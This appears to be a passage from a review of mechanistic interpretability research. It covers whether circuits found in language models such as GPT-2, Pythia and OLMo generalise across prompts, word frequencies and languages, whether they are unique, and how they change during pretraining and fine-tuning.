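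Wu and colleagues argue that because nobody can test every template, a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, and an intervention on a known circuit may fail on new wording. In one case they describe, patching a circuit to encourage plural verbs made the model favour singular ones. They also tried models trained to have very few nonzero weights, hoping these would reuse one circuit across templates. Circuit overlap between templates did rise as the weights became sparser, but overlap between unrelated tasks rose by a comparable amount, so the models may just have been using the same parts for more purposes.

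*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about the same grammatical task, describing an agreement circuit that generalises to other templates, to naturalistic sentences, and to subjects and verbs left out of the search for the circuit. The circuit's sufficiency score was 83% on its main template and between 81% and 88% on most altered versions, which shifted the subject and the verb to other positions. The exception was the version that added an adverb just before the verb. Activations from other templates worked in a template called SIMPLE, but activations from SIMPLE did not work well in the others.

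Both results can be right, because the studies tested different things. Wu and colleagues mainly compared which edges rank highest on each prompt, whereas the agreement study tested whether one circuit could control the verb across templates. The second test is more relevant to predicting what an intervention will do, but the adverb result shows that even a robust circuit can fail after a small, seemingly irrelevant change.

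### The same heads with different signals

All these searches score edges by comparing a prompt with an altered partner. Franco and colleagues avoid the partner with ACC++, a method that traces a circuit from one run of the model on one prompt. It starts from how a head decides where to attend. Before normalisation, the attention score from position *d* to position *s* is

*x*<sub>*d*</sub><sup>T</sup> Ω *x*<sub>*s*</sub>,

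where *x*<sub>*d*</sub> and *x*<sub>*s*</sub> are the vectors at the two positions and Ω is a matrix computed from the head's weights. A standard decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions. Each pair acts as a channel, in that an earlier component affects the head's attention by writing along one of these directions.

A signal is one component's output along one channel. ACC++ ranks the signals by their effect on the head's attention and removes them, strongest first, until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges, and ACC++ repeats the procedure for the heads that sent them.

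Franco and colleagues applied ACC++ to 3,000 name-completion prompts that covered 15 wordings and both name orders. GPT-2's circuits split cleanly by name order, with no clear effect of wording. Pythia-160M's circuits grouped by wording instead, and the circuits of the larger Gemma-2 2B grouped by neither. A set of prompt variants that reveals differences between circuits in one model could therefore miss them in another.

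Rai and colleagues' scores show that name order also affects how well a circuit works in GPT-2. On prompts that name the other person first, the circuit for subject-first prompts scores 0.55, close to the 0.59 of the circuit for that order. On prompts that name the subject first, the circuit for the other order scores only 0.52, compared with 0.85 for the subject-first circuit.

Head 9.9, one of the original name movers, appears in the representative circuit for each order but receives very different signals in the two cases. When the right name comes second, four heads mark it with a signal that Franco and colleagues label "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 uses this signal to find the name. When the right name comes first, the head relies on more general cues about repetition and sentence structure. A language model generated the labels from text where each signal is strong,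 so they are suggestive at best. The labels passed a statistical test for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 and 31% in Gemma.

The difference between heads and signals is larger across languages. Franco and colleagues translated name-completion prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced them in mGPT, a multilingual model. Most of the active heads and MLP blocks were the same in all four languages, but many signals were specific to one language. Circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, with Spanish and Portuguese the most mixed. The distance between two languages' circuits correlated at 0.83 with the grammatical distance between the languages, but four languages give only six pairs.

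Whether a circuit carries over thus depends partly on how finely you describe it. Li and Subramani found the same for single tasks. They defined a task's circuit as the parts that appear in the circuits of at least half its prompts. With EAP-IG, this shared circuit typically covered 88.6% of a prompt's own circuit when the parts were attention heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were single neurons.

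### Circuit stability and generalisation

Several of these researchers treat variation between circuits as a problem for the person interpreting the model. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, asks whether a model that changes its circuit from one version of a task to another also generalises worse.

Sun avoids choosing a cutoff for which edges belong to the circuit. A soft circuit *c* gives every edge *e* a number instead, the average change in a performance measure *L* when that edge is ablated:

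*c*(*e*) = E[*L*(model without *e*) − *L*(full model)].

A partition divides a task into subtasks, for example additions sorted by number of digits, and each subtask *s* has its own soft circuit *c*<sub>*s*</sub>. The similarity *K* of two soft circuits is the rank correlation of their edges, which is 1 if both put the edges in the same order of importance. To measure stability, one draws two subtasks at random, in proportion to how common they are, and averages *K* over such draws. A model is ε-circuit stable if

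min over partitions of E[*K*(*c*<sub>*s*</sub>, *c*<sub>*s*′</sub>)] > ε.

The minimum is over a set of partitions the researcher chooses, so a model has to be stable under the least favourable one. Two subtasks are α-equivalent if their *K* is at least α.

Sun's first case study is addition in Gemma-2 2B. The numbers have one to eight digits, which gives 64 subtasks, one for each pair of lengths. At α = 0.4 the subtasks all belong to one family, but at 0.6 they split into about five. Problems with a longer first number are in a different family from problems with a longer second number. There would be no reason for this split if the model used the fact that *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*. Swapping the lengths also changes Gemma's accuracy, in some cases by more than 20%.

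In the second study, the model phi-1.5 evaluated logical expressions. Parentheses make no difference to an expression like "not (True)", so the same circuit should work with or without them. But the model's circuits differed significantly, and adding parentheses cut its performance by 40%. In expressions that combine "not" and "and", parentheses can change the answer. The circuits differed there too, as they should, and performance was much steadier. Stability is therefore desirable only where the versions require the same computation, and researchers need to know in advance whether they do.

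The third study found that two larger models were more stable and more accurate on true-or-false statements about sports when prompted to reason step by step. This is the weakest of the three studies because Sun divided the prompts at random rather than by kind of problem, so the result mainly concerns how much a circuit varies from sample to sample.

Sun's measure also counts two circuits as different even if they carry out the same algorithm. Sun defends this by arguing that a model with duplicate mechanisms is needlessly complex and likely to generalise worse, and Wu and colleagues make a similar argument. Three case studies are too few to establish that claim, and all three show only a correlation between stability and accuracy.

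In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same 2,000 problems in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. For each format, they took the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores. Models whose English neurons overlapped more with their digit neurons tended to be more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and not significant for Italian.

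This fits with Rai and colleagues' tests of Llama, where both the circuit and the ability carried over to worded questions. Those questions still contained digits, and the model answered almost all of them correctly.

For single problems, the circuit measure predicts failure better than success. The model almost always failed on worded problems that hardly engaged the digit neurons. It did better on problems that engaged them, but still often failed. In a closer look at Llama-3.1-8B, the model's uncertainty about its next token predicted correctness about as well as the circuit measure in English and clearly better in Spanish and Italian. Uncertainty also takes much less computation to measure, but in all three languages the circuit measure added some information beyond it.

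## Different circuits that do the same computation

Rai and colleagues argued for separate mechanisms because the circuits they found fail on each other's prompts. Other comparisons rely mainly on edge overlap and treat low overlap as a sign that the model works differently. Makou and colleagues tested this inference by changing only how common the words were, keeping the task and prompt format fixed. ACDC returned different circuits for rare and common words, but further tests gave no reliable evidence that those circuits compute different things. Makou and colleagues call this mismatch phantom specialisation.

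### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again. The model has to supply the target, which it can do with the induction algorithm. All the words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands, which run from fairly rare to very common in the training text. Within a band, the most common word is about 3.5 times as frequent as the least common. Makou and colleagues matched the bands for word length and added a control condition that draws on all four bands in proportion to frequency.

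The study used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The four larger models get at least 92.9% of the prompts right in every band, so rare words barely make the task harder for them. The smallest gets only 30% to 67% right, so its circuits are a poor guide to how models do the task.

For each model and condition, Makou and colleagues drew three fresh sets of prompts and ran ACDC on each, which produced 75 circuits. They chose each model's pruning threshold on the control condition and used it for every band, so differences between bands can't come from tuning the threshold to each band. In the four larger models, every circuit recovers at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Removing any of the 75 circuits reduces the model's accuracy to 0.44% or less.

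The circuits look specialised for word frequency. In all five models, two circuits from the same frequency band overlap more than two from different bands. In the largest model, circuits for the rarest words contain 3.2% of all edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common words. Circuits from the two rarer bands reach 92.1% accuracy on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands reach only 71.7% on the rarer ones. From these results alone, a researcher could conclude that Pythia has extra circuitry for rare words.

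But the difference in overlap is much smaller than the variation within a band. In the largest model, only 21–27% of a band's edges appear in all three of its circuits. The circuits are still interchangeable in use. Across the five models, a circuit is on average 99–102% as accurate on another extraction's prompts as on its own.

### Testing for a difference in function

If the edges found only for rare words do something special for rare words, they should help little with common ones. To test this, Makou and colleagues took the edges that all five conditions share, which they call the universal core. They added the edges found in only one band and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the other conditions. The transfer efficiency is

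mean gain on the other conditions / gain on the band the edges came from.

A value of 1 means that the edges help equally everywhere, and a value near 0 means that they help only their own band.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Gain on own band (points) | Gain on other conditions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
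| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

The efficiency is 81% in the smallest model and 93–97% in the others. Adding the same number of random edges raises accuracy by only 1–3 points, so the band-specific edges do contribute to accuracy, but their effect is nearly the same for every band. They are also unstable, with 87–93% appearing in only one of a band's three extractions.

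An advantage of about two points on the home band remains and is statistically significant in all five models. Makou and colleagues attribute it to resample ablation because it disappears under zero ablation. This explanation is not very convincing for the three largest models, because zero ablation reduces their accuracy to near chance and leaves almost nothing to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage is no longer significant, but it is larger in those three models, at five to seven points, so a weak real effect is still possible.

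A further test measures how much of a circuit the bands share. The universal core alone retains 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. This drop is weak evidence of specialisation, because it disappears under a looser definition of the core. In the models above 70 million parameters, edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% of the missing accuracy. ACDC seems to choose somewhat arbitrarily among interchangeable routes, so few edges appear in every condition. The heads that do the copying are much more stable. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of induction belong to the universal core.

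Makou and colleagues also copied the residual stream at the last position from a run on one prompt into a run on another, using pairs from the same band and from different bands, and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's target. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, and the success rates for same-band and different-band pairs differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. However, they report this at the layer where copying works best. In three of the five models that is the last layer, where the residual stream probably already contains the answer. The result shows that the models represent the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but it is little evidence of how they reached it.

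Word frequency does have one clear effect. When Makou and colleagues converted each layer's residual stream into a prediction, the prediction settled on the final answer about 78–90% of the way through the layers for rare words and 61–72% for common ones. They could not establish why rare words took more layers.

### Testing edges or whole components

These results depend on testing the exact edges that ACDC selected, which Makou and colleagues call edge-level evaluation. Most circuit studies use a more lenient source-level evaluation, which keeps all of a head's outgoing edges if the search selected at least one of them.

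The universal core of the largest model scores about 12% at the edge level and about 97% at the source level, a gap of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model the gap is 22 points. A high source-level score on new prompts may therefore come from connections that were never part of the claimed circuit. For GPT-2's name circuit, however, ablating edges gave higher scores than ablating heads.

### Could the tests have missed a difference?

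A method that never detects specialisation would produce the same results, so Makou and colleagues built a task with two known routes. The first token of each prompt is a cue that sets which route the model must use. The model must either copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the prompt's final word, or ignore the rest of the context and answer from a table of word pairs it memorised in training.

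Seven of ten small transformers learned both rules. In six of the seven, ablating the attention heads above the first layer impaired copying and left the memorised answers intact, while ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. The usual procedure detected the split in all six. Circuits for the two routes overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one route, and transfer efficiency was −0.06. But these routes are about as different as two routes can be, so the control doesn't show that the tests would separate routes that share most of their parts, as two routes in a pretrained model might.

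For the frequency bands, the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting a home-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and could easily miss a smaller one. ACDC also keeps or drops an edge at all token positions at once, so the tests would miss a difference between two bands that use the same edge at different positions.

The main pattern also appears in subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose "is" or "are" despite a nearer noun of the opposite number. Across three bands matched for word length, transfer efficiency was 94–99%. The home-band advantage was at most 1.9 points and statistically significant in only one model. Rare-word circuits were not consistently larger here, and in four of the five models they transferred worse than common-word circuits. The uneven transfer in the copying task therefore looks like a result of circuit size, since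 a larger circuit is more likely to contain the components needed for another band.

### How many valid circuits there can be

In a small enough network, researchers can count every valid circuit instead of sampling a few. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They found 85 subnetworks that compute XOR perfectly on their own. The neurons in each subnetwork can be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways on average.

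They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behave like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. Across many such networks, the median number of circuit readings grew from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network to compute several gates together reduced the number of readings, up to about four gates, which suggests that a network with more to compute has less room for alternatives.

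XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from added noise), so an explanation has little to account for. Méloux and colleagues point out that many explanations may be harmless if each one predicts the network's behaviour and supports successful interventions. This argument is weaker when someone applies an explanation to new inputs, because two circuits that give the same outputs on the original inputs may differ on others.

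In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one circuit for name completion in GPT-2 small, then searched for another with a penalty on reusing the first one's edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96, an overlap of 4.1%, compared with about 2% for random sets of those sizes. With every other edge set to zero, each circuit still ranks the right name above the wrong one on 100% of the prompts.

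Chen and colleagues' experiment shows convincingly that success in isolation doesn't single out one circuit, but it is weaker evidence about how many mechanisms the model uses. They conclude that several mechanisms are at work in normal operation, unlike the backup heads that take over only after an ablation. But when they removed either circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 46%, roughly chance for a choice between two names, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's edges remained. The second circuit therefore doesn't work as a backup for the first inside the full model. A search that optimises for accuracy may also put together a circuit that GPT-2 doesn't normally use.

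Circuits can also differ because the search is noisy. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* separates this instability from non-uniqueness, which would remain even with unlimited data. It reports that circuits from random resamples of the same prompts overlapped by 0.56 on average, while circuits from paraphrased prompts overlapped by 0.80. Circuits for two wordings could therefore differ less than circuits do from resampling alone.

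Changing the search settings had an even larger effect. In one Llama model, a Greater-Than circuit overlapped by only 0.086 with the most typical circuit for that task. However, these circuits have at most 33 edges, so substituting a few changes the overlap a lot. Many also match the model poorly, and the name-completion circuits in the same comparison disagreed with it on at least 69% of prompts. The suggested remedy is to run the search on 100 resamples and call a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds a tentative threshold of 0.8.

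### Shared components, different tasks

Circuits can also share components without sharing a mechanism. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components that appear in the circuits of all six tasks they studied, from addition to science questions. Of these, 14 are MLP blocks, which plausibly do general work that any task needs, so finding them again on new prompts is little evidence that a particular mechanism has carried over.

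Circuits made of single neurons vary more from prompt to prompt than circuits made of components, but they are much more specific to a task. Removing a task's own neuron circuit lowers accuracy on that task by 29.4 percentage points more than removing another task's neuron circuit does. For component circuits, the difference is 0.7 points.

Li and Subramani also tested sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. On average, recurring features made up 17% of a prompt's circuit, compared with 9% for neurons and over 90% for components. Features were about as specific to a task as neurons. None of the three kinds of unit gave circuits that were both stable across prompts and specific to a task.

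Li and Subramani also followed component circuits through the pretraining of OLMo-2-1B. For each prompt, they measured the share of its circuit made up of components found on at least 95% of the task's prompts. This share was 44–67% within the first 32 billion tokens and fell to 0–26%, depending on the task, for most of the remaining run. The decline is hard to interpret because the model was near chance on most of the tasks for most of that time, and a stable circuit for a task the model can't yet do is little evidence of how it will later do it.

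### Why some circuits transfer and others fail

These results differ from the 136 comparisons by Rai and colleagues, in which fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions, partly because the studies changed different things. Putting new words in a fixed template keeps the rule, the length and the position of the answer the same. Rai and colleagues changed the length and the position of the answer, among other things. All nine pairs transferred both ways in their sequence-completion task, which is the closest of their tasks to Makou and colleagues' copying task.

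*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that the amount of change matters. It takes circuits that distinguish living from non-living things and tests them on related tasks. When only the sentence openings or only the expected completions changed, the circuits mostly still gave right answers, though changing the completions substantially reduced their faithfulness. When both changed, the circuits often failed even where the full model succeeded.

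Edge overlap does not explain why Pythia-1.4B's circuits carry over better than Qwen's. Qwen's circuits for the first and eighth object in a list overlap by 0.41, more than Pythia's circuits for different frequency bands do. Yet Qwen's first-object circuit scores 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object, while the Pythia circuits largely work across bands. Both studies selected edges between whole components, so neither could detect a head that receives different signals on different prompts. Franco and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2.

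The studies also use different standards for success. Makou and colleagues mainly ask whether the same edges help as much elsewhere as at home. Rai and colleagues ask whether a borrowed circuit does as well as the one found on the target prompts. An extra experiment in Pythia-160M shows how much this matters. Makou and colleagues removed the ten unrelated words from the copying prompts and searched for a new circuit:

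| Circuit found on | Accuracy on short prompts | Accuracy on full prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Full prompts | 88.9% | 92.4% |

Each circuit keeps more than 96% of its original accuracy when tested on the other circuit's prompts. Makou and colleagues count this as successful transfer. But on the full prompts, the short-prompt circuit is 12 points less accurate than the circuit found on those prompts. By Rai and colleagues' standard, with its typical noise floor of 0.056, this pair would probably transfer in only one direction, although Rai and colleagues score logit differences instead of accuracy.

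A one-way failure may therefore mean only that the borrowed circuit lacks some edges of a shared mechanism. Rai and colleagues' search method, EAP-IG, makes such gaps more likely. Makou and colleagues compared EAP-IG and ACDC circuits with the same number of edges. In models above 160 million parameters, the EAP-IG circuits recovered at most 15% of the model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits recovered at least 79%. They suggest that EAP-IG can return sets of edges that don't connect because it ranks each edge separately.

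When Makou and colleagues repeated searches on the same kind of prompt, they found circuits with very different edges but almost identical accuracy. Search noise of that kind would not explain a failure as large as the drop from 0.93 to 0.27. The failure in both directions between names and letters in GPT-2 is also well above the noise level. The small failures might still be noise, because Rai and colleagues compared only one circuit per variant. Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches per condition, and five for models with a billion parameters or more, then keeping only the edges that most of the searches select. Transfer tests on those edges would show which of the small failures persist.

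## Circuits followed through pretraining in the Pythia models

Most of the comparisons so far kept a model's weights fixed and changed the prompts. But developers often keep training a model after researchers have studied it. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through the pretraining of the Pythia models. They found that individual heads can lose their roles while the algorithm the heads carry out together stays much the same.

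### Four tasks at 154 checkpoints

Each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints. Eleven come from the first 512 training steps and the rest from every thousandth step up to 143,000. A step covers 2.1 million tokens, so the whole run covers about 300 billion.

Tigges and colleagues tested the models on name completion, Greater-Than, subject–verb agreement and a pronoun task, in which the model should continue "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he". In models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they ran EAP-IG at each checkpoint and kept the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the full model's performance. They measured only behaviour in the 6.9 and 12 billion parameter models.

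All the models except the smallest learned each task after similar amounts of text and ended up about equally good at it. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn faster. On name completion, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, and the two largest learned at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model.

The heads these tasks depend on also appeared at similar times. To detect them, Tigges and colleagues scored each head in a circuit for each possible role. For name movers, they took the model's early representation of a name and passed it through the matrix that turns what the head attends to into its output. The copy score is the share of prompts for which the name was among the five tokens this output promoted most. Successor heads, which help with Greater-Than, promote the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday".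 Their score is the share of such pairs for which the head promotes the right successor more than any other candidate.

In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in name-completion performance. This timing suggests that the heads limit how early even a large model can learn the task, though Tigges and colleagues did not test this by making the heads appear earlier or later.

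### Heads that change roles

In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 (head 6 in layer 4) became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, 5.9, lost its role towards the end of training, as head 11.0 became a stronger successor head. The model's performance on the tasks remained stable. Tigges and colleagues suggest that other heads may compensate when one loses its role, as GPT-2's backup name movers do after an ablation, but they leave the mechanism to future work.

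A claim about a particular head can therefore stop being true as training continues. Someone who identified head 4.6 as a name mover at 20 billion tokens, and kept monitoring or editing it for that reason, would have been working on the wrong head for the last 90% of training.

### Measuring whether the algorithm persists

Tigges and colleagues first worked out how the fully trained Pythia-160M completes names. Its circuit resembles GPT-2's. One difference is the role of copy suppression heads, which lower the score of an earlier word that the model is already likely to predict. In GPT-2 they lower the score of the correct name, whereas in Pythia they lower the score of the repeated name, which helps the model choose correctly.

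To check whether earlier checkpoints used the same algorithm, they used path patching, which measures how much one head (the sender) affects the output through particular later heads (the receivers):

1. Run the model on an original prompt and on an altered one, and store the heads' outputs.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the altered run and the other heads held at their original outputs. Record what the receivers would now compute.
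3. Run the original prompt once more with the receivers set to the recorded values. The change in the logit difference is the sender's effect through those receivers.

They scored each step of the algorithm by dividing the effect of the heads with the expected role by the effect of all the heads that feed the same receivers. For example, if the heads that feed the name movers had a combined effect of 2 on the logit difference, and the S-inhibition heads accounted for 1.2 of it, the score would be 60%.

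| Step | Receivers | Heads with the expected role | How a head qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeat | S-inhibition heads | Induction and duplicate-token heads | Above-average score for either pattern |
| Redirect attention | Name movers | S-inhibition heads | Ablating its position signal moves the name movers' attention from the right name to the subject and lowers the logit difference |
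| Choose the name | Final output | Name movers and copy suppression heads | Role score above 10% |

They reclassified the heads at each checkpoint, so the scores track roles rather than particular heads. When head 4.6 stopped moving names, they stopped counting it and counted any head that had taken over that role.

They computed the scores at every Pythia-160M checkpoint from the point where all the head types were in the circuit, and at about a third of the checkpoints in larger models up to 2.8 billion parameters. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. None shifted sharply when heads changed roles.

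The scores were also high in the larger models, although researchers originally worked out the algorithm in the smallest model tested. The division of roles varies with size. Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit and detects the repeat through induction alone, while the larger models use both induction and duplicate-token heads. A researcher who studied only the 160M model would have correctly predicted the algorithm's three steps in the larger models but missed the duplicate-token heads.

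Tigges and colleagues argue that the scores would fall if unfamiliar heads took over any step. This is true if they took over the step completely, but at a score of 50%, half of the effect comes from heads that fit none of the expected roles, and those heads could change what they do without affecting the score.

The scores could also miss a change in algorithm if the new one used the same kinds of heads. For example, a model could switch from dropping the repeated name to weighing the evidence against each name, and every score could stay the same. Running each checkpoint on prompts that repeat both names would be a better test.

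The evidence for a stable algorithm is also limited to name completion. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can learn and note that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions. The Pythia models share an architecture and a training dataset, so similarities between them may not extend to other model families.

### Changes in circuit membership and size

For all four tasks, Tigges and colleagues measured how many components each checkpoint's circuit shared with earlier circuits, weighting recent ones more heavily. Overlap was generally higher and steadier in larger models. The pronoun circuit changed substantially even late in training. Overlap with the final circuit rose over training but fluctuated often between neighbouring checkpoints.

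Some of these ups and downs are probably search noise, since EAP-IG finds different circuits with different samples of prompts. Wu and colleagues tried to reduce this variation in samples of 1,000 prompts, whereas Tigges and colleagues used 70 for names and pronouns and 200 for the other two tasks. Without repeated searches at a single checkpoint, we can't tell how much of the change came from training. The loss of head 4.6's role is less likely to be search noise, because the copy score measures what the head does, not how highly the search ranks its edges.

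Larger models had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and average number of components was 0.9 for Greater-Than, 0.72 for name completion and for subject–verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. With only six model sizes, the last three correlations could easily be due to chance. Tigges and colleagues suggest that larger models use more heads for the same role instead of giving each head a narrower one. Circuit size fluctuated considerably during some training runs, so a change in size is weak evidence that the algorithm has changed.

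### Turnover in other model families

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) followed induction heads through the training of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLP parameters for each token. Xu gave the models sequences of random tokens with one repeated pair, and counted a head as an induction head if its attention to the correct position was at least 50 times its attention to a typical position.

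In each of the three models, the first induction heads to appear had an overlap of only 0.29 to 0.33 with those at the end of training. The final sets contain only three or four heads, so a single head changes the overlap a lot. OLMo 1B lost no heads, and its overlap is low only because the set grew from one head to three. The other two models lost strong heads. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads fell from more than 150 times the typical attention to 3 times or less.

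Xu then ablated the heads that had lost the pattern. In Pythia 1B, removing three of them lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points early in training but made no real difference at the end. By then they had become attention sinks, heads that mostly attend to the first token whatever it is. But in OLMoE, removing head 6.1 still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points at the end, from a baseline of only 4–5%. It had become a duplicate-token head, and Xu shows that another duplicate-token head, which had never been an induction head, was also necessary for the task.

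A head can therefore fail the test for its old role and still belong to the circuit. Tigges and colleagues' score for detecting the repeat allows for heads that switch between induction and duplicate-token roles, because it counts both types together rather than induction heads alone.

The attention heads involved in factual recall also change during training. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) examined OLMo-7B at 40 checkpoints between 20 and 838 billion tokens, and again at the end of training, after 2,731 billion. The prompts covered capitals, company headquarters, film directors and similar facts. The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Heads that contributed across whole sentences were fairly stable, while those active only for the answers to particular facts changed most. Between the last intermediate checkpoint and the finished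 model, the overlap for these answer-specific heads was 0.2.

That interval covers about 1.9 trillion tokens, more than two thirds of the run, so 0.2 doesn't mean the heads were still changing quickly at the end. Hakimi and colleagues defined roles by where a head contributes, not by what it computes, and traced contributions without ablating anything. Their results support the finding that heads change roles, but they can't show whether the method of recalling facts stayed the same. The MLP blocks looked steadier, but each combines thousands of neurons, which could hide changes inside it.

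Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied features inside the layers instead of comparing heads. They used crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on several checkpoints together so that a single list of features describes all of them. They estimated each feature's effect on subject–verb agreement at each checkpoint, then divided the size of that effect by the total over the checkpoints. If three checkpoints are compared, a feature that matters equally at all of them scores 0.33 at each, and a feature that matters at only one scores 1 there.

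In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion and then levelled off, but the features behind it kept changing. Early features often responded to word fragments, such as "-ans". A feature that responded to plural nouns for people had 2% of its effect at 1 billion tokens, 68% at 4 billion and 30% at 286 billion. A preposition detector had 99% of its effect at 286 billion. OLMo-1B showed a similar shift towards grammatical categories over a longer period. In the multilingual BLOOM-1B, languages written in the Latin script came to share more features between 55 and 341 billion tokens, while performance changed little.

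These findings are the clearest signs that a model can revise its method for a task after mastering the task. They don't contradict the stable name-completion scores, because Tigges and colleagues had no such scores for agreement. But Bayazit and colleagues studied only the middle layer, estimated effects from gradients and interpreted the features by hand. The model could also be applying the same broad procedure to more general features, just as an induction circuit can copy different kinds of words.

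### Before the mature circuit forms

Tigges and colleagues score the algorithm only from the point when all the expected head types are in place. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied the period just before that and found that the Pythia models go through a stage when they favor the wrong name. After about 4 billion tokens of training, Pythia-160M chose the right name on only 31.7% of prompts, although its text prediction was still improving overall.

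They traced part of the error to a set of heads that copy the repeated name to the end of the prompt. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.80, from −0.75. When they changed the name that the heads read at its first mention, the heads' contribution shifted to the new name, which supports the claim that the heads copy the name.

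At the low point, the computation that later corrects the error was barely active. In the finished 160M model, head 8.9 lowers the repeated name's logit more than any other head does, and it directs 93% of its attention from the final position to that name's second mention. At the low point, it directed under 1% there. Dahiya and Blondin then replaced only this head's weights in the early model with its final ones. The logit difference rose to 0.85, about 35% of the way to its final value. The same experiment closed 68% of the gap in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B model.

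Replacing the model's internal state at the repeated name's second mention raised the early 160M model's logit difference by 0.95 but lowered the finished model's by 4.12. The early model therefore isn't just a weaker version of the finished one, and an intervention designed on the finished model would have had the opposite effect early on. The effect also reversed in OLMo-1B, though the early increase was only 0.045. Dahiya and Blondin found related reversals in two separately trained GPT-2 models and on Greater-Than, but they don't claim that the same copying heads are responsible.

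*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar order in OLMo-2, using prompts in which either two labels appear twice each or four appear once each. At the earliest checkpoint tested, the 1B and 7B models both already copied a repeated label, and they later learned to withhold a label when none was repeated. The 7B model mostly did so by 42 billion tokens, but the 1B model only began to between 315 and 839 billion. The similar learning times across the Pythia models therefore don't extend to this behaviour. OLMo-2 1B began to do this only after training on more text than any Pythia model was trained on in total.

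## An entity-tracking circuit before and after fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested whether a circuit from before fine-tuning still works afterwards. They found an entity-tracking circuit in Llama-7B and ran it unchanged in three fine-tuned versions of the model, where it reached 88–97% of each model's accuracy. Later studies of harder tasks and other kinds of training found larger changes.

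### The boxes task and its circuit

The task is entity binding, as in Rai and colleagues' tests, with seven boxes in every prompt. A prompt might begin with "The apple is in Box F" and end with "Box F contains the", leaving the model to name the object. The list puts the object before the box and the ending puts the box first, so the model can't answer by copying whatever followed the same phrase earlier. Picking one of the seven objects at random would be right 14% of the time.

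Prakash and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output, keeping the heads that most affected the probability of the right object. They then pruned the 90 heads they had kept to 72, in four groups. (A head counts once for each position where it acts, so the 72 include only 67 different heads.)

| Group | Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure reader | 5 | The first "F" | Collect information about that part of the list |
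| Position detector | 20 | The second "F" | Detect where in the list the object is |
| Position transmitter | 7 | The final "the" | Pass the position on |
| Value fetcher | 40 | The final "the" | Attend to the object at that position and raise its probability |

To establish these roles, the researchers copied head outputs from one prompt into another. For example, the original prompt might ask about the third box and the other prompt about the first. The model should then name the first object in its own list if the copied outputs carry a position, or an object from the other prompt if they carry the object itself. The researchers used an optimisation procedure to select the heads in each group that best produced each predicted answer.

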